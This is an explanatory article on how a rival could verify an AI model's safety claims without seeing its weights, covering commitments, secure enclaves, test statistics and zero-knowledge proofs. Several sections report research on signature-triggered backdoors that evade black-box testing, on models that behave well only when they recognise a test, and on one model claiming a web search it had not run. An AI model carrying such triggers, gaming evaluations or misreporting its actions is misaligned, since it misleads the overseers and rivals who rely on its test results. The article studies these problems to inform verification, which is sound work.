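# Which AI alignment properties a rival could verify without seeing the model's weights

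## Proving a model's safety to a rival while keeping the weights secret

Confidential verification of an AI model means checking a claim about the model without getting a copy of it. A developer might need this to convince a competitor or a hostile government that its model is safe. Handing over the model would be the most direct way to do so, but the model is also what the rival would most like to have. Researchers are working on three alternatives. Zero-knowledge proofs show mathematically that a computation on secret data gave a stated result. Secure enclaves are parts of a computer that its owner should not be able to read or alter, where an agreed test can be run. Independent evaluators are people both sides trust to inspect the model and report only what the agreement allows.

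The subject became political in 2026. On 17 May, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together over a hundred researchers and engineers to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the summary of that meeting, attributes part of the demand for such evidence to competition, since developers and countries might agree to slow down together but few will do it alone while others race ahead. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, proposed a plan to slow the pace of AI improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps: embedding outside evaluators in each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments "while taking seriously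 the challenges of verifying compliance". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published two months later, names China as the partner in the third step and adds that the United States should keep its export controls. The two countries would therefore be checking each other's claims while still competing hard.

### Weights, and why developers guard them

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that multiplies and adds them. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made those predictions better. The weights of the most powerful models fill several terabytes of memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes AI work on this scale as a billion-dollar undertaking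 that needs thousands of specialised chips. The resulting weights can be copied onto a few disks. Anyone with a copy can run the model, study it, and train it further until it no longer refuses anything.

Fortune (2026), reporting on a July letter in which AI company staff asked for tools to verify a slowdown, noted that some experts see nuclear arms control as a template. The comparison fails in one important respect because, unlike counting missiles, copying the weights gives an inspector the thing being inspected. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish sensitive information, such as a data centre's location, from information that is valuable in itself, such as weights and training algorithms. A rival gains little directly from knowing where a data centre is, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A rival that obtains the weights or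 training algorithms gains their economic benefit immediately, and perhaps a strategic benefit in time.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues against designing inspections around this secrecy, because states can already steal most of what AI companies know by bribing or coercing insiders, by hacking, or by waiting for staff to change jobs. It concludes that mutual inspection by humans, with broad access to both sides' laboratories, would reveal little that doesn't leak anyway, so states needn't wait for better technology. This may well be true of research ideas, which staff can remember. The argument looks weaker for the weights, because several terabytes are harder to steal unnoticed than an idea, and a developer that thinks theft is likely may still refuse an inspection that would make it certain.

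### Why a rival cannot take the claim on trust

A developer has an obvious motive to say its model is safe even if it isn't. A rival that wrongly believes the claim is also harmed. Suppose one state holds back its own models until they pass safety tests because another state has promised to do the same. Baker and colleagues point out that if the promise is false, the honest state still faces the hazards of the other's untested models and has also weakened its own industry.

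*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, yet each does better by racing while the other holds back. Restraint can last if the two sides deal with each other repeatedly and each can find out when the other cheats. Some made-up numbers show how much the speed of detection matters. Suppose a side gets 3 points a round when both hold back, 1 when both race, and 5 when it races alone, and that both race from then on once cheating is detected. Let δ, from 0 to 1, be how much a side values the next round relative to the present one. If cheating is detected after *k* rounds, it brings no net gain as long as δ*ᵏ* is at least one half. Detection after one round therefore requires a δ of at least 0.5 to sustain restraint, and detection after ten rounds requires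 about 0.93. If cheating is never detected, no δ below 1 is enough.

A rival can test a developer's public product by opening an account and asking the chatbot for help with a weapon, but Baker and colleagues list the limits of such tests. The developer may run other models, or other versions, that the public never sees. A dishonest developer might recognise the tester from the questions or the internet address and serve a better-behaved model. The product's answers also do not show how the developer trained the model, which may be what the rival wants to know.

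A check does not have to be perfect. Testifying in 1988 about the treaty that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe, George Shultz, the American secretary of state, conceded that there is "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but defended the treaty as verifiable enough. Harack and colleagues plan for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that cheats when it thinks it won't get caught. A check works against such a party if it is likely enough to detect cheating.

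### Prover, verifier and commitment

In computer science terms, the prover tries to convince others of a claim about its own model, and the verifier checks the claim without trusting the prover. The prover can be a company, or a government that answers for the companies on its territory. The verifier can be the rival or someone acting for it. Under a reciprocal agreement, each side is both prover and verifier, so any method it proposes for checking the other's models will also be used on its own.

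The verifier first needs to know which model the claim is about, because a test is worthless if the prover can show the testers one file and run another. The prover can fix the file in advance with a commitment, a short fingerprint that identifies a file without revealing it. The simplest kind comes from a hash function, a public recipe that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The common hash function SHA-256 always gives 64 characters. The string begins 2cf24dba for a file that contains only the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello", so changing a single letter gives a string with no visible relation to the first. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same fingerprint. The prover can therefore publish the fingerprint of its weights before the test, and a program that both sides have inspected can then hash the file that enters the test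 and check that the fingerprints match.

A plain hash commits a developer to a file but doesn't fully hide its contents, because anyone who guesses the contents can hash the guess and check whether the hashes match. Nobody will guess several terabytes of secret weights, but a rival who suspects that a supposedly original model is a renamed copy of a public one could confirm it this way. The standard remedy is to add a long random string to the file before hashing and keep that string secret. More elaborate commitments, which let a prover show facts about parts of the file, need similar care. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving that a language model produced a given output, reopens its commitment in every proof and exposes some of the model's intermediate values. The paper limits the system to models whose weights are already public, where this does no harm. A provider that used it for a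 secret model would end up revealing the model.

Secrecy also limits what the commitment can prove. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint of public weights from the released file, but when the weights are secret, an outsider knows only that the prover has committed to a particular file. That file might be the model that serves millions of people or a better-behaved one that the developer made for the inspection, so other evidence has to show that it is the deployed model.

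### Three kinds of verifier

How strong a check has to be depends on who the verifier is. One possible piece of evidence is a signed record of the software a processor has loaded, which many recent processors can produce using a key inside the chip. Suppose the developer's server produces such a record and, according to it, only the committed model answered a set of test questions.

A customer would probably be content with that, because the customer's worry is that the provider has secretly substituted something cheaper. *NanoZK* (2026), another system for proving a model's outputs, guards against a provider that uses a different model, rounds the weights to fewer digits or deletes some of them without notice, or makes up the output. Customer and provider are both willing to trust the chip maker as a neutral party, and a provider that tampered with its own chips to save on computing costs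 would risk a lot for a modest gain. If the check misses the cheating, the customer has overpaid for bad answers.

A competing company is a more awkward audience because it wants to know how the model works and has the expertise to learn from small leaks, such as the model's size or speed. But it usually can't enter the developer's data centre or order a chip maker to hand over keys, and courts can enforce its contracts. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, judges that today's enclave technology is probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, and puts commercial models in that category.

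The same signed record may be worth very little to a hostile state, partly because of the risk of physical access. Researchers have shown that someone who can attach a device to the wiring between a processor and its memory can extract secrets from current enclaves. Intel (2025) responded that such attacks are outside the scope of its product's protections, and AMD, the other large maker of such processors, took the same position, SecurityWeek reported. A dishonest prover who houses the server may be able to forge the record, while a verifier who houses it may be able to read out the weights.

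The other reason is that a rival may not trust the chip maker. The Chinese government has more cause than a customer in Ohio to doubt a key that Nvidia put in a chip, because Nvidia is an American company subject to American law. Washington has the same cause to doubt a chip from Huawei. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any scheme that relies on features inside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 survey of such schemes, says two states would likely find it difficult to gain mutual confidence in existing chips. It suggests running the sensitive part of a check in a data centre that both sides trust, with little information allowed out and staff who have limited outside contact. Harack writes that "it might be foolhardy to bet against" the United States or China if either tried hard to break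 current enclaves.

A company that calls its model "verifiable" is making an incomplete claim unless it specifies who can verify it. A verification method can work well in commerce for years without anyone testing it against an opponent that has a national laboratory and the help of chipmakers.

### A claim about weapons requests

For example, a developer might tell a rival that its model helps with a weapons request less than once in a thousand tries. The rival may be a company that will hold back its own release if the claim is true, or a state that has signed an agreement to do the same.

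If a model helped with exactly one in a thousand dangerous requests, it would still pass a test of a thousand independent requests about 37 per cent of the time. Bringing that chance below 5 per cent takes roughly three thousand requests. The rival also has to know which requests were in the test and what counted as help, because a model that refuses three thousand crude requests may still answer a patient chemist who splits the question into harmless-looking parts.

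A sound check could establish that a particular weights file produced particular scores on a set of three thousand requests. The scores are only evidence about the model's alignment, including whether it would behave the same way in other hands. Baker and colleagues point out that after a treaty verifier confirms that a model scores below some limit, someone still has to show that the limit is a good measure of the danger.

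The rival wants to learn whether the figure is right and whether it holds for the model that the developer actually runs. It also needs to keep its test questions secret. Good questions about biological weapons may themselves contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that saw them in advance could, as Harack warns, "teach to the test" and produce a model that refuses those questions and few others. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification equipment, therefore lists the test questions among the things to withhold, along with the weights and the training data.

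The developer wants the rival to believe the figure, and under a reciprocal deal it wants the same figure for the rival's model. It will hide the weights and the training methods. It will probably want to hide the model's answers too, since a transcript of the one try in a thousand that went wrong could show how capable the model is and might amount to weapons advice. The developer therefore has reason to insist that the test output almost nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest that the test program could output only "pass" or "fail", and that its rules could let it run the model but not read individual weights at will. That result would carry one bit of information, compared with sixteen trillion bits in a two-terabyte file of weights.

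Such a narrow output protects the developer's secrets, but the developer can't tell whether its model failed a fair test or one the rival made impossible to pass. Letting the developer read the questions would allow it to check, but would also make cheating easier.

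## What it takes to verify an alignment claim

The claim about weapons requests is fairly modest because it covers one kind of behaviour and allows for some failures. "This model is aligned" could mean much more, and a rival can't check it until someone specifies what it means. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how broad AI governance goals can become concrete claims that another country could check. There are at least six such claims about alignment, and they need different evidence.

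| Claim | What it is about | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| This score came from this model | One past event | A trustworthy record of the test, tied to the committed weights |
| The model behaves well on a stated distribution of inputs | A rate | A random sample of those inputs and a reliable way to score the answers |
| The model never does X on any input | Every possible input | A mathematical proof, or surrounding software that makes X impossible |
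| The model has, or lacks, a certain motive | A cause inside the model | Access to its internals and a tested account of how motives show up there |
| The developer trained the model in a certain way | A history | Complete records of the data, the code and the random numbers used |
| Safeguards oversee every running copy | Every copy and every chip | An inventory of the hardware and a check on each machine |

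In the second row, a distribution means a source of inputs together with how often each kind comes up. A sample of inputs can support a claim about a rate, but not a claim about every possible input. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts that are a hundred pieces long. A single bad answer in the sample would refute the claim that the model never does X, but the sample can't establish that claim, however many good answers it contains.

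That leaves mathematical proof, which is hard to get. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects results showing that no method can check general programs in all cases, and that checking even simple properties is NP-complete for networks made of ReLUs, a very simple kind of artificial neuron. NP-complete means roughly that the time every known method needs can grow explosively with the size of the network. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no universal procedure could certify the safe behaviour of a highly capable AI infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. These results concern the worst case, so a developer might still prove a property of one particular model. A developer can also make some behaviour impossible by restricting the software that runs the model. For example,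 a model can't send an email if that software has no way of sending one.

Claims about motive raise a different problem, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. *Position* (2026), a paper on the safety claims that regulators now ask for, describes one possible kind of evidence. The developer compares the model's internal structure before and after safety training to show that the structure supposed to produce the good behaviour emerged during that training. A rival would need some access to both versions and a reason to believe that the structure does what the developer says.

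Facts about training are useful mainly when combined with other evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for tamper-proof devices attached to AI chips, says that it is difficult to establish a model's safety properties from technical facts about its training, and that tests of the finished model are more informative. The claim about safeguards is that they cover every copy of the model, so one unmonitored copy would make it false.

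### From a computation to safety

Suppose the developer's model refuses all 3,000 weapons requests in an agreed test, and the rival receives a valid cryptographic proof of that score. To conclude that the model is safe, the rival still has to accept three things:

1. The committed model really produced the score.
2. The score shows that the model rarely helps with weapons requests.
3. A model that rarely helps with weapons requests is less dangerous in the way the rival cares about.

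Cryptography and secure hardware can establish only that the model produced the score, though in principle they do this well. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that would very probably catch a provider that committed to a safety-trained model and then answered requests with a version whose safety training had been removed. But such a proof covers only the calculation from the weights and inputs to the score. If the scoring program mistakes a coded recipe for a refusal, the proof will still be valid even though the score is wrong.

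Judging whether the score supports the claim about behaviour requires expertise in statistics and test design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the science of evaluations is at an early stage, and that many important properties may therefore be impossible to verify even if engineers solve the security problems and can confirm that the right model is being tested.

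Whether the behaviour matters for safety depends on the threat. A low rate of help with weapons matters a lot if the danger is a member of the public using the chatbot, but much less if it is a thief with a copy of the weights, because refusals are easy to remove. *Towards Verifiable AI* cites earlier work in which further training on as few as 100 examples removed them, at a cost of under $200 for a model with 70 billion weights. A rival worried about theft would do better to ask about the developer's security than about its model's refusals.

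### What 3,000 clean tests support

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and a tester draws *n* requests independently at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the tester sees none, the usual 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

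Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. Kaur (2026) applies the same mathematics to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The 95 per cent is how often the test would catch a model whose failure rate is at the limit. The probability that this particular model is below the limit also depends on how much reason the rival had to suspect it beforehand.

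A run of 3,000 tests without a failure supports the claim that the model fails on fewer than one in a thousand requests of the tested kind. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much people use the model. Over a billion such requests, a rate just under one in a thousand means almost a million failures. A model that failed once in a million requests would still fail about a thousand times, and it would pass the 3,000-request test 99.7 per cent of the time. The tester would need three billion clean results to support a claim of "under one in a billion".

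The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, and they often aren't. Test writers often write many variants of one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the next. If the 3,000 requests come in families of 25, each with a modest internal correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to roughly 880 independent requests under Kaur's correction. The bound then rises to about one in 300.

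The two sides should also fix the number of tests in advance. A developer that kept testing until 3,000 requests in a row produced no failures would eventually succeed even with a model that fails one time in a thousand, after about 19,000 requests on average. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next request will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, and the bound stays valid no matter when testing stops. A bound on unseen kinds of failure suits a developer that repairs faults as they turn up.

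In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test request is to produce a harmful answer, even when the model refuses it on most tries. They found that the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows, so a developer can extrapolate from a small test to heavier use. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of the misuse cases. The method assumes that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies.

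A tester can also get more evidence from each attempt by probing harder. Kaur gives the example of an expert campaign that would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If the campaign fails, that result is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. With a fixed list of prompts, it would take about 4,400 answers without a failure to get equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 answers rather than once in 1,000. But the 90 per cent figure can be trusted only if the testers have tried the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur notes that developers almost never report doing so.

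### When the tests don't resemble real use

These bounds apply to the distribution that the test requests came from, and Kaur shows that they imply little about any other. Suppose a model fails only on one kind of request, which almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all of its real traffic. The test may find no failures, however long it is, even though the model will fail nearly every time someone uses it.

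A system's record in one setting may not carry over to another. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) recounts how the designers of Ariane 5 reused a whole Ariane 4 subsystem, including its software, and tested it less because it had already worked in use. The paper supposes, for the sake of argument, that the component had worked without error on all 116 Ariane 4 missions. By the rule of three, that record would support a failure rate below about 2.6 per cent on an Ariane 4 flight. But Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, and its first launch in 1996 ended in an explosion after the reused software failed.

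For language models, the mismatch between tests and ordinary use is easy to measure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, against 5.38 per cent of those from real traffic. A model that can tell the difference won't necessarily act on it, but a rival can hardly assume that it won't.

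To address this, Williams and colleagues test on real conversations. They take exchanges between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next reply. The resulting forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates seen after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the software they tested with and the software the public used. An agreed test in a sealed room would also have to reproduce these details of the public software.

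A rival wouldn't normally have the developer's chat logs, but it could make reasonably good forecasts from public conversations. The average forecast based on public conversations was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. Rare disasters are harder to detect, because a simulation of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in ten million.

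### A trigger that no test will find

The failures so far have been accidents, which more or better tests might find. A dishonest developer could deliberately plant one where testing won't find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this using digital signatures, which computers also use to check that a software update is genuine. A backdoor here is a hidden trigger, an input feature that makes the model do something its developer has chosen.

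1. In a digital signature scheme, a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one.
2. A developer can build the public-key check into a model. The altered model reads part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the developer chose. Otherwise it answers exactly as the original model would.
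3. The two models therefore differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature.
4. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs has to find such an input to tell the models apart. Without the secret key, that means forging a signature.

Therefore, no feasible amount of testing can rule out the trigger. By this argument, a state could show inspectors a model that refuses every weapons request they send but still answers requests that the state's own laboratories sign.

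The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The formal result covers classifiers of any design, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The four steps don't depend on the output being a category, so the reasoning should also apply to a chatbot. It does depend on the tester being unable to see the weights. The construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who can read the model's internals, although even that person couldn't produce an input that triggers it.

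Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result, in which the inspector sees all the weights and the training data and still can't tell whether the model has a trigger. The result covers only two simple families of network with a single hidden layer, and it rests on more specific assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. To plant the trigger, the developer runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. A proof of honest training would therefore miss the trigger unless it also covered the random numbers, which the rival could supply or the two sides could generate together. The stronger result does not extend to large language models, which have many layers and change a great deal after their random start, so for those models only the result about testing from outside is firm.

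### Removing a trigger without finding it

Two of the same cryptographers later argued that a defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*). They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The method comes from an old trick for repairing faulty programs. Suppose a program adds whole numbers, wrapping round to zero at some limit, and gets 15 per cent of sums wrong, scattered at random. To find *x* + *y*, you pick a random number *u*, have the program work out *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then have it add the two results, so that *u* cancels. Each of the three calls goes wrong 15 per cent of the time, so the answer is right more often than not. Repeating this with fresh values of *u* and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, without anyone having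 to find out which sums the program gets wrong.

The same approach can neutralise a backdoor by replacing one suspicious input with several random ones that the attacker couldn't have prepared for. It would suit a rival because it needs no access to the weights. But it works only if the right answer to one input can be calculated from the right answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the correct answers lie close to certain mathematical functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. The right reply to a chemist's question has no known structure like this. Even if it did, the rival would need to know that the developer always ran the model inside the repair procedure, including when no inspector was present.

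Cruder triggers are easier to deal with. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that write by filling in blanks, a short round of retraining on 512 ordinary prompts cut the average success rate of the planted triggers from 95 per cent to 1 per cent. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more general limit on attackers who can only slip mislabelled examples into the training data. If the training process could learn the trigger from those examples, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn it too, by repeating the process. The proof doesn't cover triggers introduced through the random numbers or through direct changes to the weights, and a developer could use either method. These results therefore help a developer that fears someone has poisoned its data much more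 than they help a rival that fears the developer planted a trigger itself.

### The limit set by what the developer can find out

A zero-knowledge proof or a test in an enclave gives a rival the result of some computation on the developer's model. The developer has the weights, the training records and the logs, so given the same test questions it could run the same computation and learn at least as much. Kaur uses a theorem of information theory to show that rescoring or repackaging a test result can't increase the evidence it carries. A cryptographic proof that the result is genuine gives the rival a reason to believe it, but adds no information about the model. So a developer can't show a rival more about its model's alignment than the developer could establish for itself.

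The rival may be better at testing than the developer. It might ask questions the developer never thought of and find a fault the developer missed. The most it could verify is therefore what both sides' best methods would reveal to someone with full access, which may be more than the developer knows today. In practice, the rival will usually learn much less. For instance, an honest developer knows that it has planted no signed trigger, but it can't demonstrate this by letting the rival test the model from outside.

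An honest developer can be wrong about its own model. Suppose the model has refused all 3,000 weapons requests, and the developer sincerely believes that it would refuse them anywhere, but it actually refuses only when a request looks like a test. The developer commits to the weights, both sides approve the test program, the enclave works as promised, and the rival receives a valid proof of a perfect score. The rival then has strong evidence that the developer didn't cheat, but it now shares the developer's false belief about the model.

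*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this case. A model's behaviour may depend on both the conversation and any clue that it is being tested. If a model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it sees the clue would produce the same test results, no analysis of those results can distinguish them. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained one from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The trained model complied fully when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, and less reliably when the prompt only implied one.

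That model was constructed deliberately, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces the same thing. But there is some reason for concern, because in the alignment tests that Williams and colleagues examined, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in 62 to 76 per cent of samples, compared with 0.12 per cent in real traffic. They could see this because the model wrote out its reasoning in readable form, and they warn that future models may not.

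Tests that the model couldn't recognise as tests might have helped the mistaken developer and its rival. Probes of the model's activations might have helped too, if someone had shown that they detect what the model is trying to do. A stronger proof system would have made no difference. The rival could even supply the better test, which would show the developer that its own model had been fooling it.

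## Zero-knowledge proofs of evaluation results

A rival with the weights could check a developer's test score by rerunning the test. A zero-knowledge proof replaces that second run. The developer runs the test on its own computers and produces a proof, a file that the rival checks against the fingerprint the developer published beforehand. The rival doesn't need the weights for this check, which takes much less work than running the test.

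*ZKLLMPOT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines what a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's test results must guarantee. Completeness means that the rival accepts every honest proof of a true claim. Soundness means that a dishonest developer has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. Zero knowledge means that the rival learns nothing about the model's weights, or the activations it computes, except that the claim is true.

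Cryptographers call a proof system zero-knowledge if someone without the weights could write a fake record of the whole exchange that looks just like a real one. The rival could have written such a record itself, so reading the real one teaches it nothing about the weights. These fakes don't undermine soundness, because the faker may choose the rival's random questions in advance, which a real prover can't do.

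### Turning a model into exact arithmetic

Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, which keep only a few significant digits. The chip rounds after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A proof needs arithmetic with a single right answer, so the developer multiplies every weight by a fixed scale and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.7342 becomes 734.

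These whole numbers then go into a finite field, a number system that wraps round at a prime number as a clock does at twelve. With the prime 97, 60 + 50 is 13, and −3 is 94. Division is also exact. Half of 1 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. Liang and colleagues use a prime 77 digits long, so large that the model's own numbers won't wrap round by accident. The size also helps to catch cheating, because two different curves with simple formulas can meet at only a few of the field's points.

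### Checking a product without seeing the weights

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying tables of weights by tables of activations. Each entry in the result is a sum of products. For example, if the weights are 2 and 5 and the activations are 3 and 1, the entry is 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. A method from the early 1990s called sumcheck lets a verifier check a developer's claims about such sums without redoing them.

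1. The developer draws a straight line through the weights, *w*(*x*) = 2 + 3*x*, which equals 2 at *x* = 0 and 5 at *x* = 1. The line through the activations is *a*(*x*) = 3 − 2*x*. Multiplying the two lines gives the curve *g*(*x*) = 6 + 5*x* − 6*x*².
2. The developer sends the formula for *g*. The rival checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 6 + 5 = 11.
3. The rival picks a random value of *x*, say 10, and works out that *g*(10) = −544.
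4. The developer proves from its commitments that *w*(10) = 32 and *a*(10) = −17. Their product is −544, so the rival accepts.

The last step needs a commitment that lets the developer prove the value of the committed line at one point without revealing the rest of the line. A plain hash of the file can't do this.

If the developer had claimed 12, it would have had to send a different curve whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. That curve can meet the true one at no more than two points. The false claim would pass the check only if the rival's random *x* fell at one of those points, and with a 77-digit prime the chance of that is less than one in 10⁷⁶.

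In this small example, the formula for *g* reveals a lot about the weights. A zero-knowledge version adds random numbers that hide the real values and cancel out in the checks.

For longer sums, the two sides repeat the exchange, and each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes twelve rounds. Multiplying two tables with 4,096 rows and columns produces nearly 17 million such sums. The rival checks them all together by giving each entry in the result a random weight and asking about the weighted total, which will almost certainly be wrong if any entry is wrong. Computing the full result takes about 69 billion individual multiplications, while the check takes twelve rounds and a few openings of the commitments.

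### Lookup tables and the finished proof

A model also uses functions that aren't sums of products, such as the exponential that helps turn its raw scores into probabilities. For these, both sides agree on a table that lists the rounded output for every rounded input. The developer then proves that each input-output pair it used appears in the table.

This check also compares two totals. The developer turns each pair into a single number *t*, and the rival picks a random number α. The developer adds up 1/(α − *t*) over all the pairs it used. It then does the same for the table's entries, counting each entry as many times as it was used. If a pair isn't in the table, its fraction has no match in the second total, so the two totals almost certainly differ.

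The complete proof starts at the score and works back through the model. At each layer, a claim about the layer's output is reduced to two claims, one about the layer's weights and one about its input. The developer proves the claim about the weights using the commitment. The input is the output of the layer below, so the same step repeats there. The last claim is about the test question, which the rival can check without help because it chose the question.

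The protocol described so far requires the rival to be online to supply random numbers. Most systems avoid this by hashing everything the developer has sent so far and using the hash as the next random number. The developer can't steer the hash, because any change to its message changes it. The developer can then write the whole proof alone and send it as one file. A short proof of this kind is called a zk-SNARK, for zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge.

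### Choosing the questions after the weights

A valid proof of a perfect score would be worth little if the developer had trained its model on the questions. Liang and colleagues deal with this through the order of events in their system, zkLLMPoT:

1. The rival chooses a scoring rule and the range of scores that counts as a pass. The developer turns the model's architecture and the scoring rule into a public list of equations, called a circuit.
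2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The rival chooses the test questions and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the questions and commits to the activations and the score.
5. The developer proves, layer by layer, that the committed weights produce that score on those questions.
6. The rival accepts if every check succeeds and the score lies in the agreed range.

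The developer can no longer change the weights by the time it sees the questions. Liang and colleagues prove that a developer has only a negligible chance of getting a wrong score accepted. They put the system's security at about 127 bits, which means that breaking it would be roughly as hard as guessing a secret string of 127 random ones and zeros.

The order protects the test only once, because the questions are a public input to the proof. The developer reads them in full and can train its next model on them. A rival that spent months writing 3,000 good questions about weapons would need new ones for the next round. It would also have given the developer any dangerous knowledge the questions contain.

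Liang and colleagues also assume that the auditor reports the result truthfully, even if it tries to extract secrets. A hostile state might falsely announce that the model had failed. The developer could respond by publishing the proof, which anyone can check. But an outsider can't tell from the proof whether the rival chose the questions after the commitment or the two sides arranged them beforehand. A dated public record of the commitment, and questions drawn at random from a large pool, would make such collusion harder.

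### What 3,000 proofs would cost

Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion, on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. Each proof covers 512 tokens, the word-pieces a model reads and writes, and takes under half a second to check. A model writes its answer one token at a time, but a single pass over the request and the finished answer can recompute every step, so the two together must fit within the 512 tokens.

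Proving the results for all 3,000 weapons requests one after another would take 34 to 49 hours on one chip for the smaller models and about four and a half days for the larger one. With a hundred chips, the proofs for the larger model would take a little over an hour. The rival could check the results in under 25 minutes. For the smaller models, it would have to download between 53 and 63 gigabytes of proofs. The developer also has to commit to the weights, which takes about half an hour for a model with 13 billion parameters, but it can reuse that commitment in later tests.

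These figures are estimates. Liang and colleagues timed a language model's main operations separately, on made-up numbers of the right size, and added the times together, rather than timing a complete proof of a real model answering a question. Some figures for the larger models come from curves fitted to smaller measurements. Softmax, the function that makes a set of scores add up to one, takes more than half of the proving time for the smaller models. The model applies it to every pair of tokens, so the time needed to prove it rises steeply with the length of the text.

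Even so, the figures fit a clear trend towards faster proofs that work for more kinds of model. The earliest proofs for machine learning used slower methods or worked only for particular kinds of image-recognition network. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. It also reports a time of about 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, using *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues), a system built to catch providers who substitute cheaper models. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) aims to cover the whole calculation. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model, and infeasible for large models.

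### FlashProve

That judgement lasted about nine months, until Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on 2 November. FlashProve is a system for proving that a committed model wrote a given reply. Researchers at Anthropic built it with colleagues from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and they list checks on an agreed slowdown among its possible uses. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. The proofs took 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

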